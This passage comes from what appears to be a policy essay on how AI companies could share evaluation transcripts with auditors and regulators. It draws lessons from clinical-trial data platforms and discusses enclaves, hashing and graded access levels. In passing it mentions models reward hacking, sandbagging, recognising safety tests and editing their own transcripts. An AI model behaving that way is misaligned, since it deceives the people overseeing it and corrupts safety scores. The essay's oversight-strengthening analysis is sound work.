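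The EMA, meanwhile, publishes reports without waiting for requests. Under its Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, it puts the clinical reports from a drug application online after the decision on the drug. Branson and colleagues explain that the reports must first be anonymized so that the chance of identifying a participant is no more than 9%. Companies can also propose redacting commercially confidential information, but the EMA decides whether to accept the redactions. It planned to address individual patients' data in a later phase.

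In January 2020 the EU Court of Justice ruled against two companies that wanted entire reports kept secret, PTC Therapeutics over a muscular dystrophy drug and MSD over a veterinary medicine. It held that the European Medicines Agency did not have to presume such reports confidential. A company that objected to release had to identify particular passages and explain specifically how releasing them would harm it.

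In practice, very little text met that standard. According to the EMA's report on the first year of publication, roughly 130 of about 1.3 million pages (0.01%) contained redactions for commercial confidentiality. The agency had accepted only about a quarter of the redactions that companies proposed. If it had accepted them all, the share would have been only about 0.04%, assuming they were spread over pages in the same way.

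That is good evidence that companies overstated how much of a clinical report was secret. It doesn't show that they had few secrets overall, because the policy doesn't cover the part of the application that describes how to manufacture the drug.

### What a transcript could give a rival

Two people familiar with the companies' negotiations told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI also feared evaluators working on their premises might take proprietary information to competitors. Another source said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. METR had this problem when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

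Transcripts can reveal trade secrets, for example by showing a company's system prompts, its software tools or the tasks on which it trains the model. This is a bigger concern for transcripts from training than for those from safety tests, although companies sometimes use similar tasks for both.

Second, a rival can use the outputs for distillation, which means training a weaker model to reproduce a stronger model's responses to a set of prompts. Chains of thought are especially useful for this because they show the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Distillation doesn't always require much data. In early 2025, researchers trained an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model, and its results in competition mathematics improved greatly. The open model already knew a lot of mathematics, so 1,000 transcripts might help less with harder or less familiar tasks.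 But a company's safety tests could easily produce that many transcripts of an agent writing software or finding security flaws, which any competitor would like its own model to do better.

AI companies have a stronger case for withholding transcripts than drug companies had for withholding trial reports. A patent usually stops competitors from selling a new drug even after they have read everything about its trials. An AI company often has only secrecy to protect a training method, and it can't undo what a rival's model has already learned. Competitors also need to do more research before a trial report helps them, but they can use a transcript almost directly in training.

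The trade-secret case for withholding outputs is also weaker because AI companies sell their models' outputs. A rival that wants a million ordinary answers can try to buy them as a customer, even if the terms of service forbid using them for training. A few thousand more from a safety test would make little difference. The company has a better reason to protect material that customers can't get, such as hidden reasoning or outputs from a model it uses only internally.

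A company could publish answers and scores for ordinary tests and show the model's reasoning only to an auditor. METR's monitors caught reward hacking almost as well without the reasoning, though it helped them more in detecting sandbagging. AI secrets also tend to lose value quickly. When a company replaces its best model every few months, a rival gains much less from a two-year-old transcript than from a recent one.

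The European approach to redaction would also suit AI companies. A company would mark the passages it wanted to remove and explain the harm of disclosing them, rather than declare a whole set of transcripts secret. Someone other than the company would then decide whether to remove them.

### Answers that could help someone do harm

In a test of weapons knowledge, the model's best answers are the most dangerous to publish, and publishing their scores adds to the danger. A novice who asks a chatbot how to grow a virus may not be able to tell a working method from a plausible mistake, but could use the scores to find answers that a specialist had approved or that matched an answer key. Many of the outputs would also come from versions of the model without safeguards, so the public could not get them from the released model. In a test of the safeguards, a prompt that defeats them is dangerous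 until the company fixes the weakness.

Publishing such records just to let readers check a percentage would be reckless. But a company can publish the scores and withhold the text. If it gave each item an arbitrary number and released the item's score and whether the model refused, outsiders could compare two models item by item and look for odd patterns without seeing any hazardous biology. They could not regrade the answers or discover that a tool had broken. The company would also have to be careful with subject labels, because attackers could use a list of the subjects on which its safeguards failed to decide where to start.

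Delayed release is more useful for hacking tests than for biology. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and most people have installed the update, a record of how to exploit it is much less dangerous. A method for making a pathogen doesn't become less dangerous in the same way, and may become easier to use as equipment gets cheaper, so some biological outputs may never be safe to publish.

Restricting dangerous outputs to trained readers with secure facilities removes most of the danger, but each extra copy adds a risk of theft. If every organisation with a copy had an independent 1% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak among five organisations would be almost 5% a year. That is a good reason to limit the number of copies, but not to make the company the only reader, since its own systems can leak too.

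### Test questions in training data

Contamination can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on the kind of test.

Suppose a model can answer 30% of the questions on a dangerous-knowledge test, and the threshold for stronger safeguards is 35%. If it has memorised the answers to a random tenth of the questions, its expected score rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30, or 37%, which is above the threshold. That could be a false alarm, which costs the company money but leaves the public safe. In a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, contamination can make the model look safer than it is. Suppose a model mishandles 10% of harmful prompts in general, but has learned to refuse the half of the test prompts that leaked. It will mishandle only 5% of the test prompts.

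Later models might also learn from published transcripts what a safety test looks like, which would increase their evaluation awareness. This would be hard to correct because they would recognize even new tests written in the same style.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that secrecy makes contamination harder to find. Developers must know what the test questions are to remove them from their training data, and outsiders can't test a company's claim to have done so without examining the questions and the model's responses.

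The argument about filtering works better for public benchmarks than for a company's confidential tests. A filter may miss reworded questions, and it only helps if developers use it. If a virology test leaks, specialists have to use scarce time to write new questions. Of the compromises the paper accepts, delayed release seems the best for tests without dangerous content. A company can publish the records when it retires the test, which may be soon because models improve so fast.

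Delay won't help with privacy, however, and may make it worse. Li points out that some of the scientists in Anthropic's dataset discussed papers that were not yet published. Those scientists will become easier to identify as the papers come out and as the AI agents that search for them improve.

### When only an auditor reads the records

All four objections apply to public release, but each is much weaker if the company shows its records to a single auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential.

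| Objection | Risk from public release | Risk from a confidential auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Anyone can try to identify real users or participants | The auditor sees private details and could mishandle them |
| Trade secrets | Every rival can study the methods and train on the outputs | Staff may later work for a rival, or remember useful ideas |
| Dangerous content | Anyone can use it, permanently | A thief could steal the auditor's copy |
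| Contamination | Later models may train on the items | Small, unless the auditor uploads items to a service that keeps them |

Auditors can easily overlook the risk that the AI tools they use to search transcripts may send each one to another company's model. Before using such a tool, they should make sure its provider won't store the text or train on it.

Trade secrets are the hardest problem with using an auditor, because people can't forget what they have learned. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second measure would reduce the risk of leaks but could weaken audits, since few people have the necessary skills and some of the most useful findings come from comparing companies. Observers could also discourage evaluators from following up on awkward findings.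 A temporary ban on evaluators taking jobs at competitors would be more reasonable.

*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, recommends vetting researchers and limiting and monitoring their access. It also notes that a company could sue researchers for breaching a contract or infringing copyright. Some respondents to the agency's consultation therefore wanted legal protection for research into AI risks. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement would need similar protection to report a dangerous finding to a regulator.

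In a statement after losing its appeal, Queen Mary University said it had argued for a similar kind of conditional access to the PACE data, which it called "controlled and confidential access". It had shared data only with researchers who signed a confidentiality agreement and already had a statistical plan. Those are sensible conditions, but the university also chose the researchers, and Geraghty was not among them. The tribunal could not order access on such terms under the Act, so it had to choose between releasing the data to everyone and leaving the university in control. A company that objects to publication will be more convincing if it lets someone else choose the auditor.

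## Ways to give access without publishing everything

The controlled access that Queen Mary University wanted for the PACE data already exists for thousands of other trials. Researchers can apply for patients' records through three main platforms: Yale's YODA project, ClinicalStudyDataRequest (CSDR), and Vivli, which opened in 2018. AI companies could copy much of this system, and they have some technical options that drug companies lack.

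### How the trial-data platforms work

A researcher first picks trials from a platform's list and submits a proposal. *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* reports that this takes 30 to 60 minutes on CSDR, and describes a proposal that included a protocol, timetable, funding sources, conflicts of interest and publication plans. Reviewers then judge the proposal. If they approve it, the researcher's institution signs an agreement on how it will use the data.

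The researcher usually works on a remote computer that holds the records and statistical software but doesn't let anyone copy the records out. *Health Data Sharing Platforms* notes that Vivli's terms vary and that some data owners allow downloads. YODA refuses requests to use data for commercial purposes or in lawsuits, according to the data statement in *Amivantamab plus lazertinib in osimertinib-relapsed EGFR-mutant advanced non-small cell lung cancer*.

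CSDR's *Metrics* (2024) shows that researchers dropped more proposals than the platform turned away. Of the 757 proposals submitted by the end of March 2024, 374 (49%) had led to data access. The platform had turned away 117 or told the researchers to resubmit, while in another 218 cases the researchers had withdrawn or stopped replying before they got any data. Vivli (2026) reports a similar pattern. Of the 2,233 requests it had received by October 2026, researchers had withdrawn 865, and data owners or reviewers had denied 281. Some researchers presumably changed their plans, but the length of the process probably put off others.

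Getting access can take months. For the four CSDR proposals from 2021 with a complete record, researchers waited an average of 5.5 months. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* reports that the reanalysts waited a median of 253 days for the ten datasets they obtained, partly because of their own lawyers. An AI auditor who waited that long would probably be studying a model several versions out of date.

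Researchers pay little by comparison. They can use Vivli's locked environment for free for 365 days and then pay a daily charge, according to the data statement in *Neoadjuvant–adjuvant pertuzumab in HER2-positive early breast cancer*.

### What the controls prevented

The platforms' lists leave out many trials. By September 2022, researchers had asked CSDR's sponsors to share data from 1,791 unlisted studies, and the sponsors had refused for 1,034 (58%). Requests for trials already on a platform succeed much more often. The European reanalysis team later picked 62 trials at random from the three platforms and had secured agreement to share 90% of them by publication.

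Whether a request is approved also depends on who decides. Pfizer turned down the European team's request on Vivli for lack of scientific merit, although a journal had already peer-reviewed and accepted the plan. YODA approved a request for the same project. Vivli's list of denied requests (Vivli, 2026) includes several reanalyses. Regeneron ruled that a project to reanalyse survival in cancer trials was outside its sharing policy. Companies refused more than 20 other requests because the projects competed with their own publication plans. An AI company that could refuse audits on that ground could block almost all of them.

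Anonymisation may remove something researchers need. In two trials of the diabetes drug semaglutide, it deleted patients' body weight, an important secondary outcome that the European team had planned to check. In another trial, one patient had been screened twice, and the team couldn't tell which two records belonged to that patient. One company confirmed that nobody could reproduce its exact figures from the anonymised data, even with the original code. None of this changed a conclusion, but such differences would matter more for an AI score a point below a danger threshold.

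Locked environments also make it hard to combine trials, because the records may be on separate platforms. *Sharing individual participant data* cites a survey in which CSDR users called analysis behind a firewall "burdensome and inadequate" for pooling patients' records. An auditor who wanted to regrade answers from several AI companies' models by one standard would have the same problem if each company kept its records on its own machines.

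### Reading records on the company's machines

The closest AI equivalent of a locked environment is a company laptop or a room at the company's offices. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing two practices from corporate mergers. A "clean room" is an isolated place, physical or digital, for studying sensitive files. A "clean team" is a group of people who may read the files but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would give them a conflict of interest. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also suggests accounts that expire automatically and a log of every file the evaluator opens.

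This method already works for frontier models, the most advanced ones. The Hugging Face investigators read transcripts at OpenAI, and Transluce is doing so now. Auditors can read the real text, follow up on anything odd and change what they look for. They still have to trust that the company has put everything relevant on the machine.

The log of opened files protects the company, but it also shows the company which answers worry the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the company can't watch or influence what the auditor does. A reasonable compromise might be for a third party to keep the log and open it only if something leaks. Companies should also let auditors take notes and work in parallel. GSK's "periscope" prevented both in Study 329.

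### The evaluator's own security

If the records leave the company, their security depends on the evaluator. METR has published its security measures as of February 2026. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone present knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can read its outputs. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a record of slips and near misses.

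METR also restricts which programs can run on its computers, requires physical security keys or similar devices for logging in, and has its security tested at least once a year. It holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which means an outside auditor judged that its controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II certificate would also cover whether the controls worked over a period of months.

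A company that says no outsider could handle its transcripts safely should explain which of these measures falls short. But the measures protect only against leaks, and they limit what readers can learn. METR tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. It also treats confirming that METR *lacks* access to something as a slip, because people could then work out by elimination what it does have access to. This is sensible security, but it makes it harder for the public to learn which companies have refused METR access.

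### Samples that the auditor draws

An auditor who can't read every output should at least choose which ones to read. The company first gives the auditor a numbered list of all the outputs, and then the auditor picks numbers at random. If the company saw those numbers before making the list, it could put its best answers in those places.

A sample drawn from the list can't show whether outputs are missing from it, so the auditor also needs an independent count, such as the billing record for the test.

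Brundage and colleagues mention randomly sampling logs as a safeguard for audits at the highest levels of assurance, but the method needs no new technology and would improve even a modest audit. Outsiders have used it in at least one prominent case involving frontier AI, the Hugging Face investigation.

Companies may refuse to hand over what the auditor picks. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors then count the refusal against the company unless it has a good reason, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records.

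### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer chip. The company loads its records in encrypted form, the auditor loads a program, and the chip runs the program on the records without showing either side what the other loaded. The chip releases only the result both sides agreed in advance to release, along with a signed statement identifying the program that ran.

An auditor could use an enclave to regrade 1,000 dangerous answers with a different AI grader and receive only the number of marks that changed. Enclaves can also run an auditor's questions on a model without showing the company the questions or giving the auditor a copy of the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a non-profit, on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, those tests covered only small systems that were not in production,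 so enclaves remain unproven on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves are inconvenient because everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

The signed statement proves which program ran, but not that the company loaded genuine or complete records. Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker. A program finds only what its author thought to look for, and few auditors would have written one to check for the bad indentation that SecureBio's staff noticed in the GPT-5.5 transcripts.

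Companies will also want to limit how many questions an auditor can ask. An auditor could ask how many of the 1,000 answers are harmful, ask the same about the first 999, and subtract to learn whether the last answer is harmful. This matters more for private conversations than for test answers.

### Hashes and proofs

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. If someone changes a comma in the file, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A company could publish the hash of its test records on the day the test ends. An auditor who received the records a year later would recalculate the hash and, if it matched, know that nobody had altered them since the company published it.

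The company can also combine the hashes of individual records in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. It can then reveal one record from a set of 1,000 and prove that the record belonged to the set by showing about ten other hashes. It should add random characters to each record before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a short record, such as a question number and a mark, and check the guess against the hash.

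Hashing each step as it happens would reveal whether an AI agent later edited its transcript. It would not reveal a record that was false when written, or a test that the company ran but never hashed. To cover unhashed tests, the company would have to register each test before starting it.

Brundage and colleagues put tamper-evident logs in their highest grade of audit, which they consider infeasible today. They mean logs across a company's whole infrastructure, which would be a huge project. But hashing the results of one evaluation takes seconds, and companies could start doing that now. No leading company is known to do it for its published safety scores.

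A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting a company convince anyone that a statement about its data is true without revealing the data. The company could publish the hash of its graded answers, a score of 31%, and a proof that 310 of the 1,000 answers in the hashed file are marked correct. Readers could then verify the company's arithmetic, but they would still have to trust its grading. Arithmetic is rarely the problem, and it wasn't in Study 329.

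A more ambitious proof would show that a particular model produced the answers. It would have to cover the model's calculations, which run to many billions for each word. No company is known to have published such a proof for a frontier model's safety score. Charnock and colleagues think zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale. If both sides accept a confidential auditor, the auditor can simply open the file and count. Proofs are more useful where nobody trusts any auditor, which might be the case for an agreement between the US and China. Brundage and colleagues have such an agreement in mind as one use for their highest grade.

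### Why the format matters

Even an honest company can hand over records that an outsider can't use. In the European reanalysis, three of the ten datasets came without a data dictionary, which explains what each column means. One trial also had no clear list of randomised patients. The reanalyst included six patients by mistake and got the list two months after asking.

AI records are at least as messy. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) gathered public results for more than 22,000 models and found them in 31 different formats. They also cite two MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, which differed because of the testing software. If a company had reported the lower score and an auditor then got the higher one, the auditor might easily suspect the company of hiding its model's ability.

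*Every Eval Ever* offers a shared format for evaluation results. Its main file records who ran the test, which model they tested and how, the settings, and what the score means. An optional second file holds the item-level outputs, including prompts, answers, marks and, for agents, every tool call. Converters translate the logs of three common testing programs, including Inspect AI, so companies that use one of them would not have to reformat records by hand. If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as unknown instead of assuming a default. Nobody can edit a record once the archive accepts it, and corrections go in separately.

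*Evaluation Cards* builds on these files and presents them differently to researchers and policy readers. Its survey of about 100,000 public results found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the scheme's 5% limit about half the time.

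With a shared format, an auditor could write one program to count refusals or select answers for regrading and use it on every company's files. But a shared format doesn't ensure that the records are true. The item-level file in *Every Eval Ever* is also optional, so a company can adopt the format and still publish only its scores.

### Where transcripts appear in the proposed grades of access

Two proposals from January 2026 sort audits into grades with confusingly similar names. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), based on how much confidence an audit of a whole company can give. Charnock and colleagues define three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3), based on what an outside evaluator testing for dangerous abilities receives.

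| Grade | What the outsider gets from the company's own tests |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A limited amount of non-public information about the model |
| AAL-2 | Samples of the test logs, and the chance to repeat some of the tests |
| AAL-3 | Detailed logs, and authority to examine anything |
| AAL-4 | Logs that would show any tampering |
| AL1 | Statements about the tests, such as whether any results conflicted |
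| AL2 | A detailed description of the methods |
| AL3 | Full internal reports and transcripts |

Evaluators can read the model's chain of thought even at the lowest grade of either scheme, but only for their own questions. They first get item-level outputs from the company's tests at AAL-2, as samples, and at AL3, in full. AL1 instead offers assurances like the one OpenAI once gave METR, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results.

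Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-1 auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, while AAL-2 auditors could catch a company that reported only its favourable results, at least in the areas they sampled. The paper estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest grades.

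Charnock and colleagues place transcripts too high, at AL3. That level also includes full access to the model's internal calculations, which an outsider might use to reconstruct parts of the model. They suggest reserving it for cases such as a big jump in ability. Reading old transcripts on a company laptop is far less risky than full AL3 access, and arguably less risky than AL2, where evaluators can retrain the model on their own data. Charnock and colleagues do allow companies to mix levels, so a company could offer AL3 transcripts with AL1 access to the model. That would be a sensible default for anyone whose main job is to check a published score.

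The grades also differ in how much time they give evaluators. Even AL1 gives them at least 20 business days, and Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information is of little use without time to read it. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

### One biology test and three recipients

Suppose a company decides to add safeguards if its model reaches 35% on a confidential biology test with 1,000 items, and then reports a score of 31%. The model got 310 items right and 600 wrong, and refused the other 90.

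ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site, recommends giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies and to developers. For tests about weapons, it suggests that evaluators publish how they built and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples, and keep the questions themselves back. The three recipients in this case might get the following:

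| Material | Public | Contracted evaluator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, method, and counts of right, wrong and refused | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mark for each item, under an arbitrary number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Questions and answers | A few invented examples | All, on the company's machines | All, on its own secure server |
| Model without safeguards | No | Yes, through the company's servers | If it asks |
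| List of every run of the test | Number of runs | Yes | Yes, with penalties for omissions |
| Audit report | Summary and corrected score | Writes it | Full text |

The public can already see that the claim is uncertain. If the model had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 31% to 40%, so whether the claim holds depends on the 90 questions it refused. Nobody outside the lab can narrow that range without seeing the questions.

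The evaluator can put the 90 questions to the version without safeguards, which gets 30 right. That raises the score to 34%, still below the threshold. The evaluator also rereads all 310 answers marked right, without seeing the marks, and judges every one right. It then rereads a random 200 of the 600 marked wrong and finds that 14 were right. If the rest are similar, about 42 of the 600 were right, give or take 17.

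The corrected score is (310 + 30 + 42)/1,000, or 38.2%, with a sampling range of about 36.5% to 39.9%, so the model is over the threshold. With the grading errors alone, the estimate would have been 35.2% and the range would have included the threshold, so the evaluator would have had to read the other 400 wrong answers. Specialists have reread 510 answers and marked 90 new ones, which takes 30 hours at three minutes per answer.

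The regulator doesn't need to repeat this work. It can regrade a few dozen of the evaluator's answers, drawn at random, and spend its time on what only it can demand, such as the list of runs. That list might show that the company had tested the same model twice and reported the lower score. An evaluator under contract might see the list too, but couldn't punish the company for leaving something out. The regulator can also compare the answers with those from other companies' models, if they took the same test.

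The published summary would give the corrected score, the number of marks that changed, and what the company had asked the evaluator to remove. It would contain no usable biological information. The company would publish a hash of the records when the test ended, and the evaluator and the regulator would each confirm that their copy matched it. Readers would then know, without seeing any answers, that both had checked the same file and that the company hadn't changed it after learning who would read it.
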